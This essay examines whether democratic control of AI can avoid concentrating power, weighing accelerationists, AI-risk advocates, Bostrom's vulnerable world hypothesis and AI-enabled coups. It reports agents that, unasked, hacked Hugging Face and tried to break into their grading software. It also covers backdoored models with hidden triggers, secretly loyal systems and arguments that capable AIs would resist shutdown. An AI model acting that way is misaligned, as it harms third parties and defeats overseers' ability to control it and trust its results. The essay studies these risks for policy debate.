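# Whether democratic control of powerful technology can avoid concentrating power

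## What democratic control means, and what the two camps want

Democratic control of a technology means that the people it affects, or officials who answer to them, make the decisions about it and can later reverse them. Governments and towns tried to arrange this for atomic energy in the 1940s and for gene-splicing in the 1970s. Since about 2023, people have been having much the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI). The question is who should decide what happens to a technology that could remake or wreck a society, and whether that can be everyone.

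When a company is about to train an AI system more capable than any before it, someone has to decide whether the training starts, what the finished system may do, who gets to use it and who can shut it off. A country's people cannot all meet to make these decisions, but they can elect a government that sends an inspector, answer a questionnaire, own part of the company, or run copies of the system at home. Each of these is called democracy. All of them should prevent a concentration of power, in which a small group decides for everyone else and nobody outside the group can stop or remove it.

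Some technical facts limit who can decide anything. Training a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, takes so much compute (chips and running time on them) that very few organizations can pay for it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of global cloud computing, according to *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025). Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. A company that keeps this file on its own servers can sell access to the model and later change or withdraw it. If the company publishes the file instead, the model has open weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model, and the company cannot take it back.

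### Four things that people call democratic

Elected control means control through a government that voters can remove. For example, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to submit safety plans, undergo independent audits and answer for harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a milder law, SB 53, followed. Elected officials made these decisions, whether or not the veto was wise.

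Public input means asking the public what a technology should do, with or without a promise to act on the answer. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, has run pilot "alignment assemblies" to collect public views on AI, including one with OpenAI. Public ownership means a state or a public fund holds shares or assets. SB 53 is a small example because, according to Tran, it puts money toward public computing. Wide access means many people can run or change the technology themselves, as they could after Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model in 2023.

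Siddarth divides the subject differently in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, separating the democratization of use, development, benefits and governance. Use and development correspond roughly to wide access, and benefits overlap with public ownership. She includes public input, shared standards bodies and cooperatives that own data under governance. Elections hardly figure in her scheme, which is a gap because only a government can compel an unwilling company.

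The four can also conflict. A majority could plausibly vote to forbid access. In polling that a commenter quoted beneath a forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. A government that acted on that view would be exercising elected control while shutting down wide access. Wide access can also limit elected control, because once a company publishes a model's weights, a later majority cannot recall them. And if a public fund holds shares that carry no votes, citizens receive dividends but have no say in the company's decisions.

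Public input has its own weakness, since the host can end it. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, later bought by Google, has described a nine-member outside ethics board that Google set up after two years of work. The board could not block a technology and saw only what the company chose to show it. One appointee was a conservative whose past remarks on transgender and gay people set off a campaign against her. Members resigned, and the board was finished within about a week. By Suleyman's account, the company concluded that the exercise was a waste of time.

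### Masley's objection to majority rule

Andy Masley, who tells the Suleyman story in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, thinks much of the talk about democratic AI is dangerous. Masley distinguishes two ideas of democracy. In the pluralist kind, people with very different beliefs have votes and veto points over how the state governs them, and no group can use these to force its way of living on the rest. The homogenizing kind rests on the belief that the good majority already shares the right values and that society should follow them.

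His example is a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, whose residents vote on everything built there. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but most voters believe it would serve a false religion, so the town never gets one. A rule that sounded fine ("a town should control its own resources") let one group decide how another may worship.

Masley sees the same thing in disputes over data centers, the buildings that house the compute. Opponents often say that no one is asking for them. Masley answers that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and that people who repeat this slogan are leaving those users out. He thinks it would be obviously wrong to ban a product that a quarter of the public likes, half hates and the rest don't care about. He is equally skeptical of letting the public vote on the opinions that models express. He expects that a model shaped by such a vote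 would express uncertainty about evolution and be far more conservative than the people who call for "democratic" models would like. He points to a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, favorably than unfavorably.

One reader replied that ordinary voters do not share this view of democracy, and that someone who wants to ban fast food sees nothing undemocratic in doing so. That is probably true, but it describes what Masley fears and doesn't answer his argument. The analogy is the weaker part of that argument, because a mosque does no harm to the Catholics who vote it down, while a data center uses water, land and power that its neighbors also want. A good part of Masley's case depends on his claim that data centers burden their neighbors no more than other industry does, which he qualifies with "from what I can tell".

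He also makes large exceptions. He writes that ordinary people should have a say in whether their neighbors own nuclear weapons, and he accepts public intervention against catastrophic risks from AI and against the wealth and power accumulating in AI companies. So he mainly defends the person who wants to use a chatbot, and offers much less protection to a company building something that could endanger people who never agreed to it. His preferred remedy is for communities with different values to have powerful models of their own, but he concedes that this would not be enough if AI came to determine nearly everything that happens on Earth. Both main camps in the AI debate expect AI to have something close to that much influence. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), each side believes that AI is vastly powerful and will decide the fate of civilization.

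### The accelerationists

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with few legal limits. The text that both allies and opponents cite is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so in his view technology is the only lasting source of growth. He also argues that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it has, and eventually collapses.

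Andreessen then argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else, so slowing it means that people die who could have lived. He calls those deaths "a form of murder". His reasoning would be sound if AI could only save lives, but a comparison of fast and slow development must also include the deaths a badly made system might cause, and he does not estimate those. He lists "existential risk", the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse, among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign to demoralize the public.

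The manifesto's economic case is more careful. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Andreessen holds that the people nearest the buyer have the knowledge needed to run an economy, and that a central planner can never collect it. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces, while the rest of society gets the other 98%. That figure is an average over past innovations, and AI may not follow it. It also covers only economic value, and the public can receive nearly all of that value and still have no say over what the makers do with the technology.

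In this view, regulation tends to protect dominant firms. Andreessen counts monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture (when an industry comes to steer its own regulator) among his enemies. In an earlier 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he compared some backers of AI rules to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, saying these executives expect the rules to keep out start-ups. This is plausible, since a license that costs every applicant the same is a small expense for a large company but may put a new one out of business. California's experience with SB 53 fits the argument poorly. Major industry players opposed the bill, as Tran reports, which suggests they didn't expect it to protect them, though Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, endorsed it.

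A stranger branch of the camp calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up. Life does this well, intelligence does it better, and a capitalist economy is itself a kind of intelligence that finds resources and puts them to use. They conclude that people should help this process along. A reader of the *Notes* replied with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The objection is sound, because nobody has a duty to bring about an outcome just because physics favors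 it.

The accelerationists' case against central control does not depend on their claims about physics. They argue that regulators work from simple models of a system too complicated to predict, that regulators suppress the variety that lets a society adapt, and that a hierarchy has no protection when the people at its top are corrupt. In a recorded conversation from March 2023, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, one participant described the alternative to acceleration as giving "the keys to a few hall monitors". AI-risk advocates have to answer this argument about concentrated power.

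Accelerationists disagree about where advancing technology will lead. Andreessen insists that the machines work for people. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular loyalty to biological life and expect intelligence to move to other materials. Most followers may hold neither view. A contributor to *What is up with e/acc*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes them as people who like new technology, think a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and see a ban on AI much as they would see a ban on penicillin. A commenter in another LessWrong thread, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, traces the dispute with the other camp to a single belief, that markets alone will keep AI doing what people want.

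The United States government reached a similar policy in 2026, but its reason was national rivalry. Mint's *Trump's AI game plan* reports that on September 29 President Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology and described a race with China that would have a winner, a loser and probably no second place. He argued that existing law, enforced by the Justice Department and the FBI, already covers AI, and that the companies should regulate themselves beyond that. The same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to 'self-police'* reports that the accord commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing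 ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Voters elected Trump, and a later president can drop his policy, so this counts as elected control in the ordinary sense. Yet in polling from the year before, quoted under plex's post, only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Voters decide many issues with a single vote, and AI policy rarely determines the result.

### The AI-risk advocates

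AI-risk advocates hold that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that governments or companies should slow, restrict or stop it until it is safe. Their broadest public statement, a single sentence from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The prohibition would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the statement. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists the institute's concerns, from lost jobs and civil liberties to human extinction.

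More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the one-sentence statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, a pioneer of the field, alongside Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Such different people could sign the same statement partly because it omits details. Nobody has said who would judge that the scientists agree, or whether "buy-in" means a referendum, an act of Congress or a favorable poll.

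Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest case for expecting catastrophe in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing its goals line by line. Many different inner aims could produce the same good behavior in training, so a system may come out with aims that nobody chose. If it is also far more capable than people, almost any aim gives it reasons to acquire resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Engineers usually learn from failures, but here the first serious failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want an international halt.

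Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears many of the same things but reaches a different conclusion. In a January 2026 essay, previewed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". By autumn he wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building its successors, which could speed progress beyond anyone's ability to check it. The second is that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The agents also tried to break into the software that graded their work. Amodei grants that no one was hurt and that the damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months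 a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet, perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei asks for "pacing", which means putting outside evaluators inside the companies, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Training would continue. He writes that society must have a say, and that slower progress would leave time for public deliberation. But the step he calls "democratic coordination" is coordination between companies based in democracies, with government help where the law requires it, so voters take part only through their governments. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would involve elected lawmakers directly. There he also calls stopping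 or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks careful builders can make the risks very small.

That last belief divides the camp more than anything else. Amodei has said the pessimists' case rests on a hidden assumption that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, another LessWrong discussion, replied that the pessimists have argued for this conclusion at length. Pacing only postpones the disaster if they are right, but if Amodei is right, a total halt gives up cures for diseases to avoid a danger that good engineering could manage. No experiment has settled the matter, and both sides are afraid of the one that would.

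Some critics also question whether Anthropic should be the one asking for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company is itself racing toward superintelligence and that even its best safeguards are "woefully inadequate". Others suspect a commercial motive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, records readings of the September essay that range from a marketing ploy before a stock offering to a proposal nowhere near strong enough. Anthropic was preparing a public offering, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* noted, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse the company of regulatory capture. A company with a stake in the outcome can still be right about a danger, but it is a poor choice to decide how much slowing is enough.

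### Those who reject both premises

Many scholars think the two camps share a mistake. In Tran's summary, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, like the internet and electricity, that will change a great deal but at a pace societies and governments can still set. They consider biased decisions, fraud, corporate concentration and environmental harm more pressing than superintelligence. An essay in the magazine Prospect criticizes the outlook behind both camps. It draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, who trace both accelerationists and "doomers" to one family of ideas about transcending human limits and serving the far future. The essay argues that people who reason about such distant stakes overlook whose knowledge and interests today's systems leave out. Some critics go further and argue that both camps' programs end with a few people in control.

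In 2026, agents attacked targets that no one had given them. These incidents make the simplest form of the skeptics' position harder to defend, but they do not refute it. Alberto observes that the hacks could show either a technology beyond its makers' control or ordinary negligence across the industry. The difference matters because courts and inspectors have long dealt with negligence. The skeptics want stronger consumer protection, audits of hiring software for bias, and antitrust action against the largest firms. Existing agencies and elected legislatures can do all of this in the open and undo it if it goes wrong. If AI is as powerful as the two camps believe, those tools may be too slow, and people will call for stronger ones.

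## The argument that both camps end in concentrated control

Some critics expect both accelerationism and AI-risk advocacy to lead to concentrated control. If companies build AI as fast as they can, the few able to build it will be in charge, and if governments restrict it, those who set the restrictions will be. These critics think handing the decision to the public doesn't help, because somebody has to be strong enough to enforce what the public decides. Parts of the argument come from people who agree about little else.

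If companies build AI as fast as possible:

1. Training a frontier model takes chips and money that very few organizations have.
2. A lead may compound, because a company can use its best AI to build the next one.
3. So one organization, or a handful, will be able to decide for everyone else.

If governments restrict access:

4. When enough people can use a dangerous technology, one of them will eventually cause a catastrophe with it.
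5. Preventing this takes an authority that can watch everyone and stop anyone.
6. So that authority will be able to decide for everyone else.

If the public decides:

7. A public decision either binds the people who disagree with it or it doesn't.
8. If it binds them, someone has to enforce it, and the enforcer becomes the authority that can watch and stop everyone.
9. If it doesn't bind them, they go ahead anyway, and the decision fails.

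Anyone who accepts all of this has to expect concentrated control whichever side wins. Several of the premises are weaker than they look, though.

### What a lead in AI gives its owner

The premise about chips and money holds for now. A car maker has to hire people to double its output, while the few companies that have trained an AI can run as many copies as they have chips for. According to *AI-enabled power grabs*, a briefing from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, one person with a capable enough system and enough computing power could command an army of such copies.

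It is less certain whether a lead compounds. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, and A's newest system doubles the speed of its research. Over the next six months, A does what used to be a year's work and B does six months' work, so the gap doubles. But B has now reached the point where A's speed-up began, and it gets the same speed-up. A is still six months ahead in time, although that lead now represents twice as much progress. The lead becomes decisive only if A can use those six months to do something that neither B nor a government can reverse. Meanwhile, B may close the gap by hiring A's staff, copying its methods or stealing its weights.

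Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, doubt that any country will win a monopoly, because AI research is international. That fairly describes published research, but it offers less reassurance about what a company learns from its own unreleased models.

Even a permanent lead would not prove the critics' conclusion. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, but governments still ground the ones they think are unsafe. So far, governments can also stop an AI company. The speed branch of the argument holds only if something takes that ability away.

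### Why rulers have needed other people

Until now, every ruler has depended on other people's cooperation, but AI might end that dependence. Workers produce the wealth that a government taxes, soldiers carry the guns, and officials implement orders. Any of them can refuse, or work slowly if they don't dare refuse. A president who loses an election leaves partly because the army and the civil service would probably stop obeying one who stayed. A coup succeeds only if enough soldiers and officials expect one another to go along with it. If AI did their jobs and obeyed whoever controlled it, a ruler or coup leader would no longer need their cooperation.

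80,000 Hours describes three ways a small group could use such systems to seize power, relying largely on a paper about AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. In one, people inside an AI company build systems that are secretly loyal to them and sell these to businesses, ministries and the army. In another, a commander takes over a military whose weapons will carry out unlawful orders. In the third, a political leader, possibly elected, uses AI surveillance and policing to crush the opposition.

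A little experimental evidence supports the possibility of secret loyalties. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that behaved normally until a hidden trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the triggered behavior. So an inspector could miss something a developer had planted. But nobody has shown that a system can serve a hidden master for years across a whole government, which goes far beyond responding to a trigger.

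Ordinary people could also lose their leverage without anyone planning it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper, and with each replacement they have less reason to care what people want. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a related idea "the intelligence curse", after the curse that oil can bring to oil-rich countries. A government funded by oil doesn't need a productive population, so it has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. A government funded by taxes on a few AI companies would be in much the same position.

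Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a democracy with a capable state before it struck oil, and it stayed one, which suggests democratic institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are already in place. But Norway still needed its citizens as soldiers, teachers and tax clerks after the oil arrived, and a country with very capable AI might not need people for this work.

Economic usefulness can't be the whole basis of democracy, since rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who produce little but do vote. But their votes count because officials and soldiers accept election results. Losing soldiers and officials who can refuse orders is therefore more dangerous than losing jobs, and easier to prevent by law. A legislature can require several independent people to authorize any extreme use of military AI, or require AI systems that won't take part in a coup, and 80,000 Hours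 suggests both measures. It also suggests sharing powerful AI among many groups so that they can check each other, though it admits that this has its own risks.

No government has yet replaced its army or civil service with machines, so this is a forecast. If it comes true, it applies to whoever controls the AI, including a safety agency or an elected president. That makes it the most serious part of the critics' case, because democratic control depends on the public's ability to remove its rulers.

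### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The argument for restriction starts from the opposite fear, that too many people will have dangerous abilities. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

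Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A government could close every physics department, but the former students would guess at the reason until some of them worked it out. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain scattered everywhere. After a few cities were destroyed, it would turn to paid informants, raids on private homes and execution on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because in the alternative, society breaks up into factions fighting a nuclear civil war.

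The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably intercept every dangerous act inside their borders. Nobody can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

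He thinks the general remedy for a technology that lets individuals cause mass destruction is extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

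Critics often treat this description of what safety might require in a bad case as a recommendation. The Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit that ran the alignment assemblies, writes that the hypothesis "advocates for total global surveillance". A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, objects that Bostrom makes the need for mass surveillance depend on a particular kind of black ball. The claim is conditional, as the commenter says, but the condition covers more than the killer pathogen the comment mentions. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and offers no overall judgment on whether surveillance would be worth its dangers. He does say that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and world government, and that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason.

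Bostrom's other kinds of vulnerability matter at least as much for AI. One is that a few powerful actors may have strong incentives to do something destructive, such as striking first in a nuclear crisis. He includes a race to build superintelligence in this category, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Neck tags on ordinary citizens would do almost nothing to prevent such a race. The remedy would be an agreement among the few developers involved, or an authority over them. An AI-risk advocate who fears a runaway system from a leading laboratory therefore has much less reason to want mass surveillance than one who fears a lone terrorist using AI to design pathogens.

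Writers also disagree about how much warning people will have. Schneier and Sanders cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks people will see existential dangers from AI coming and have time to change course. Bostrom replies, in effect, that seeing a danger is not enough, since the superpowers feared nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. He adds that a blogger might work out a destructive use for a published laboratory result within a week, while a surveillance system takes years to build. The blogger example fits frontier training badly, because a developer must first assemble an enormous number of chips, but it fits much better once a model's weights are public and anyone can look for harmful uses.

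In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is skeptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. The historical record can't settle this, because civilization's survival so far is consistent both with there being no black balls and with nobody having drawn one yet.

### How much difference restricting access makes

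A simple calculation shows why wide access worries people. Suppose that in any given year each user of some technology has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it catastrophically. The chance that a particular user does not is 0.999999. If there are N users, the chance that none of them does is that number multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one misuse is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

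If each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the technology in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse that year is about 1% with 10,000 users and more than 99.99% with 10 million. With 10 million users, the expected number of misuses is ten a year.

The calculation assumes that users act independently and that a small group contains the same share of dangerous people as a large one. Vetting should make the small group safer, unless the job attracts people who want power. The calculation also assumes that nobody outside the group steals the technology or discovers it separately. It covers only one year. If 10,000 people keep the technology for 70 years, the chance of at least one misuse rises to about half.

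Its most important assumption is that everyone who attempts misuse succeeds. In practice police may catch some, and defenses such as vaccines or better software may stop others. This depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether the technology makes attacking or defending cheaper. The results change a great deal with the share of attempts that fail:

| Users | Attempts that fail | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one |
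|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | none | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 10 million | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | none | 0.01 | 1% |

Cutting the number of users by a factor of a thousand therefore does as much good as stopping 999 of every 1,000 attempts, which few defenses can do. Reducing the number of malicious people helps surprisingly little, because halving their share among 10 million users still leaves the chance above 99%. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, since nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause a disaster.

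The calculation leaves out the risk that the 10,000 could together use their exclusive technology to rule everyone else. That risk grows as access narrows. Suppose defenses stop 99% of attempts at misuse, leaving a yearly misuse risk of about 10% under wide access. With the same defenses, restricting access to 10,000 people cuts that risk to 0.01%. Assuming the two disasters are equally bad, the restriction is worthwhile only if the yearly chance that those people seize power is below about 10%. Nobody has reliable figures for any of this, but advocates of either policy still have to estimate the danger their policy creates.

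### Building, permitting and forbidding

"Concentrated control" covers at least three powers that differ in how dangerous they are. A monopoly on building means only one organization may make the technology, as in proposals for a single joint AI project. A monopoly on permission means others may build it, but only with a license from one authority. A narrow power to forbid means an authority can stop specified acts and do nothing else.

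An organization with a monopoly on building AI can use it against everyone else. A licensing body has no such weapon, but it can favor its friends or delay their rivals. The US Food and Drug Administration has this kind of power over new medicines. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) recounts that, since Congress tightened the law in 1962, critics have claimed the agency's caution keeps good drugs from patients. Those complaints may be justified, but people don't expect the agency to take over the country.

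An authority with a narrow power to forbid is weaker still. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out CFCs, industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, without creating a world government. Superintelligence would be harder to ban. CFC manufacturers could switch to other chemicals and a country that cheated gained little, whereas a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a great deal. But the protocol shows that a binding international rule needn't give anyone general power over everyone else.

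Critics tend to show a need for the narrow power to forbid a technology and then draw a conclusion about a monopoly on building it. Real authorities sometimes go from one to the other too. A government that forbids private companies to build superintelligence may exempt its own military. Even Bostrom, discussing how a global body might enforce nuclear disarmament, mentions that it could keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated, so it would own the weapon it forbids.

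Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that development most of all. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he argued that fear of AI, nuclear war and other catastrophes could lead people to accept a totalitarian world state, which he associated with the Antichrist of Christian prophecy. Bostrom shares part of the worry, writing that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one dominant superpower able to impose safety on everyone else would be enough.

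Douthat replied that such a ruler might well use the tools that Thiel's own companies and investments are producing. That is a good answer, because refusing to regulate a technology doesn't prevent tyranny if a tyrant needs that technology. Thiel's argument also leaves out the options between anarchy and a world state, such as treaties like the Montreal Protocol. His warning is most useful as a reason to ask what else an enforcement agency could do with its equipment.

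The critics' premise that a few companies will monopolize frontier AI is also in tension with their premise that stopping dangerous training requires mass surveillance. If only a few organizations can afford to train frontier AI, an authority that wants to stop dangerous training needs inspectors in large data centers and records of who buys the chips, but it doesn't need to monitor anyone else. Mass surveillance becomes necessary only if dangerous AI is cheap or its weights are already public, and in that case the companies no longer have a monopoly.

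The two premises could both come true at different times. If training costs keep falling, an authority that began by watching a few data centers would have to watch more and more people to prevent the same thing. It might avoid this by guarding a later step that still requires something scarce. For example, a terrorist with a design for a pathogen must still obtain the DNA to make it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs a private synthesis machine. That would burden biologists but almost nobody else. A cyberattacker, by contrast, needs only a computer, so society would have to rely mostly on better defenses against cyberattacks.

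### Whether a public decision needs a powerful enforcer

The democratic branch of the argument depends on the assumption that a decision either binds everyone or fails. Most laws fall in between. Speed limits, for example, save lives even though many people break them. Bostrom notes that rules against greenhouse gas emissions can also work despite some cheating, because the damage builds up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterward. Much of what the public wants from AI law is similar. A law against biased hiring software can protect most applicants even if a few employers get away with using it. The dilemma holds only where one violation is enough for catastrophe, as AI-risk advocates believe is true of superintelligence.

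Schneier and Sanders think the public already has most of the tools it needs to control AI. They divide the AI debate into doomsayers, who fear extinction; reformers, who fight present harms such as racist policing software; and warriors, who talk about China and national security. They don't treat accelerationists as a separate faction. They say everyone in the debate is ultimately fighting over power and who should be accountable. They propose stronger versions of the rules that already limit corporations, more openness about how companies develop AI, and a "public option", meaning a publicly directed AI project that would compete with the private ones.

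The essay's title accuses all three factions of craving power, but its two authors offer little evidence of this against the reformers, with whom they largely agree. They also focus more on the factions' motives than on whether the factions' predictions are correct. As with Anthropic's call for a slowdown, a motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false. A public AI project would give people an alternative to the big companies, but it wouldn't require any company to stop anything, so it would do little about a private company that was close to building something catastrophic. It would also put another powerful system in the hands of whoever runs the government.

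The Collective Intelligence Project comes closest to describing the whole problem. It says that people who govern a "transformative" technology usually assume they must give up progress, participation or safety. Giving up safety leads to "capitalist acceleration", in which consumers and investors choose and the risks accumulate. Giving up participation leads to "authoritarian technocracy", in which a few trusted bodies control the technology. The project's example is China's handling of Covid, which ended in protests and a sudden reversal. Giving up progress leads to "shared stagnation", in which the public has more say but forgoes things like nuclear power and new medicines.

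The first two outcomes resemble the speed and restriction branches. In the third, shared stagnation, power stays shared but society loses inventions. If that outcome is possible, the critics are wrong that concentrated control is unavoidable. They would answer that a society that stops its inventors still needs someone to enforce the ban. It does, but a town that refuses a factory a building permit can enforce its decision with a planning board and a judge. Whether enforcement concentrates power therefore depends largely on what it takes to catch people who disobey.

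The organization wants a fourth path that keeps all three goods. It proposes better ways of finding out what people want, including citizens' assemblies and Pol.is, an online tool that Taiwanese civic technologists used to find statements with broad agreement before drafting laws. It also proposes companies that cap their investors' returns. These ideas could improve a decision and make more people accept it, but they don't address what happens when a rich company or a foreign government ignores it. Decisions made through collective intelligence need enforcement, just as ordinary votes do.

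### Dividing, limiting and revoking the enforcer's power

The critics are right that some public decisions need strong enforcement. Whether this concentrates power depends on how a government sets up the enforcer. For example, a law that forbids training runs above a certain size could divide enforcement so that no one can do much alone. One agency could inspect data centers, a court could decide whether to shut one down, and the agency's authority could expire unless the legislature votes to renew it.

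Bostrom describes a technical version that he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to consent before a surveillance system could operate, and officials would see only the information their job required, with names and faces removed where possible. He thinks clever design and cryptography might make this workable, but he does not claim that anyone has done it. Dividing power also slows its use. In his worst cases a government has hours or days to act, and a system that needs five signatures may respond too late. Training frontier AI leaves more time, so divided control suits it better than it suits a sudden biological threat.

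Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to apply the separation of powers and federalism to AI more generally. They propose that governments treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and design checks among the four. They say this status concerns what the systems do and implies nothing about consciousness. The weak point is the fourth actor's independence. If a company owns an AI and can retrain it, the AI is part of the company's power and can't check it. The proposal also assumes liberal democracies with market economies and leaves authoritarian countries to a separate inquiry, and there is no federal court above the United States and China to enforce checks between them.

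Limits on an enforcer's powers are easier to write than to keep. The powers Bostrom thinks necessary are narrow in principle, since they concern acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. But a camera that can record someone building a bomb can also record that person attending a political meeting. He admits that a surveillance system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to abuse it. Inspectors who count chips in a data center pose a smaller risk, because their equipment reveals little about anyone's politics. The safest limit is therefore to give the enforcer tools that have little use beyond the specific task of enforcement.

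Voters' ability to revoke the power makes it democratic. An agency that can shut down data centers does not hold concentrated power if voters can abolish it at the next election and it cannot stop them. The loss of popular leverage matters here too, because a right to dismiss the enforcers is of little use if they command an AI police force that obeys only them.

If voters can revoke restrictions, they can also lift a good one by mistake. A ban on superintelligence that any new government can repeal protects people only until a government does so. A permanent ban would solve this, but it would put the decision beyond the public's control, which is what the critics feared. Lifting a restriction too early could still be a worse mistake than keeping it too long, because if the pessimists are right, nobody may be left to vote again. Keeping it too long mostly delays benefits, although people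 who die waiting for a cure lose them for good.

### Five questions to ask of any form of control

Public control covers arrangements as different as an inspector and a world government, so the three-branch argument can't be right or wrong about public control in general. It has to be tested on particular arrangements, and five questions show how they differ.

1. Who decides? The answer should name the people who make the final choice. A company can consult thousands of citizens and still make the decision itself.
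2. Who can veto the decision? A veto can protect a minority, as it would have protected the Muslims in Masley's town. It can also let one company or country block something that nearly everyone else wants.
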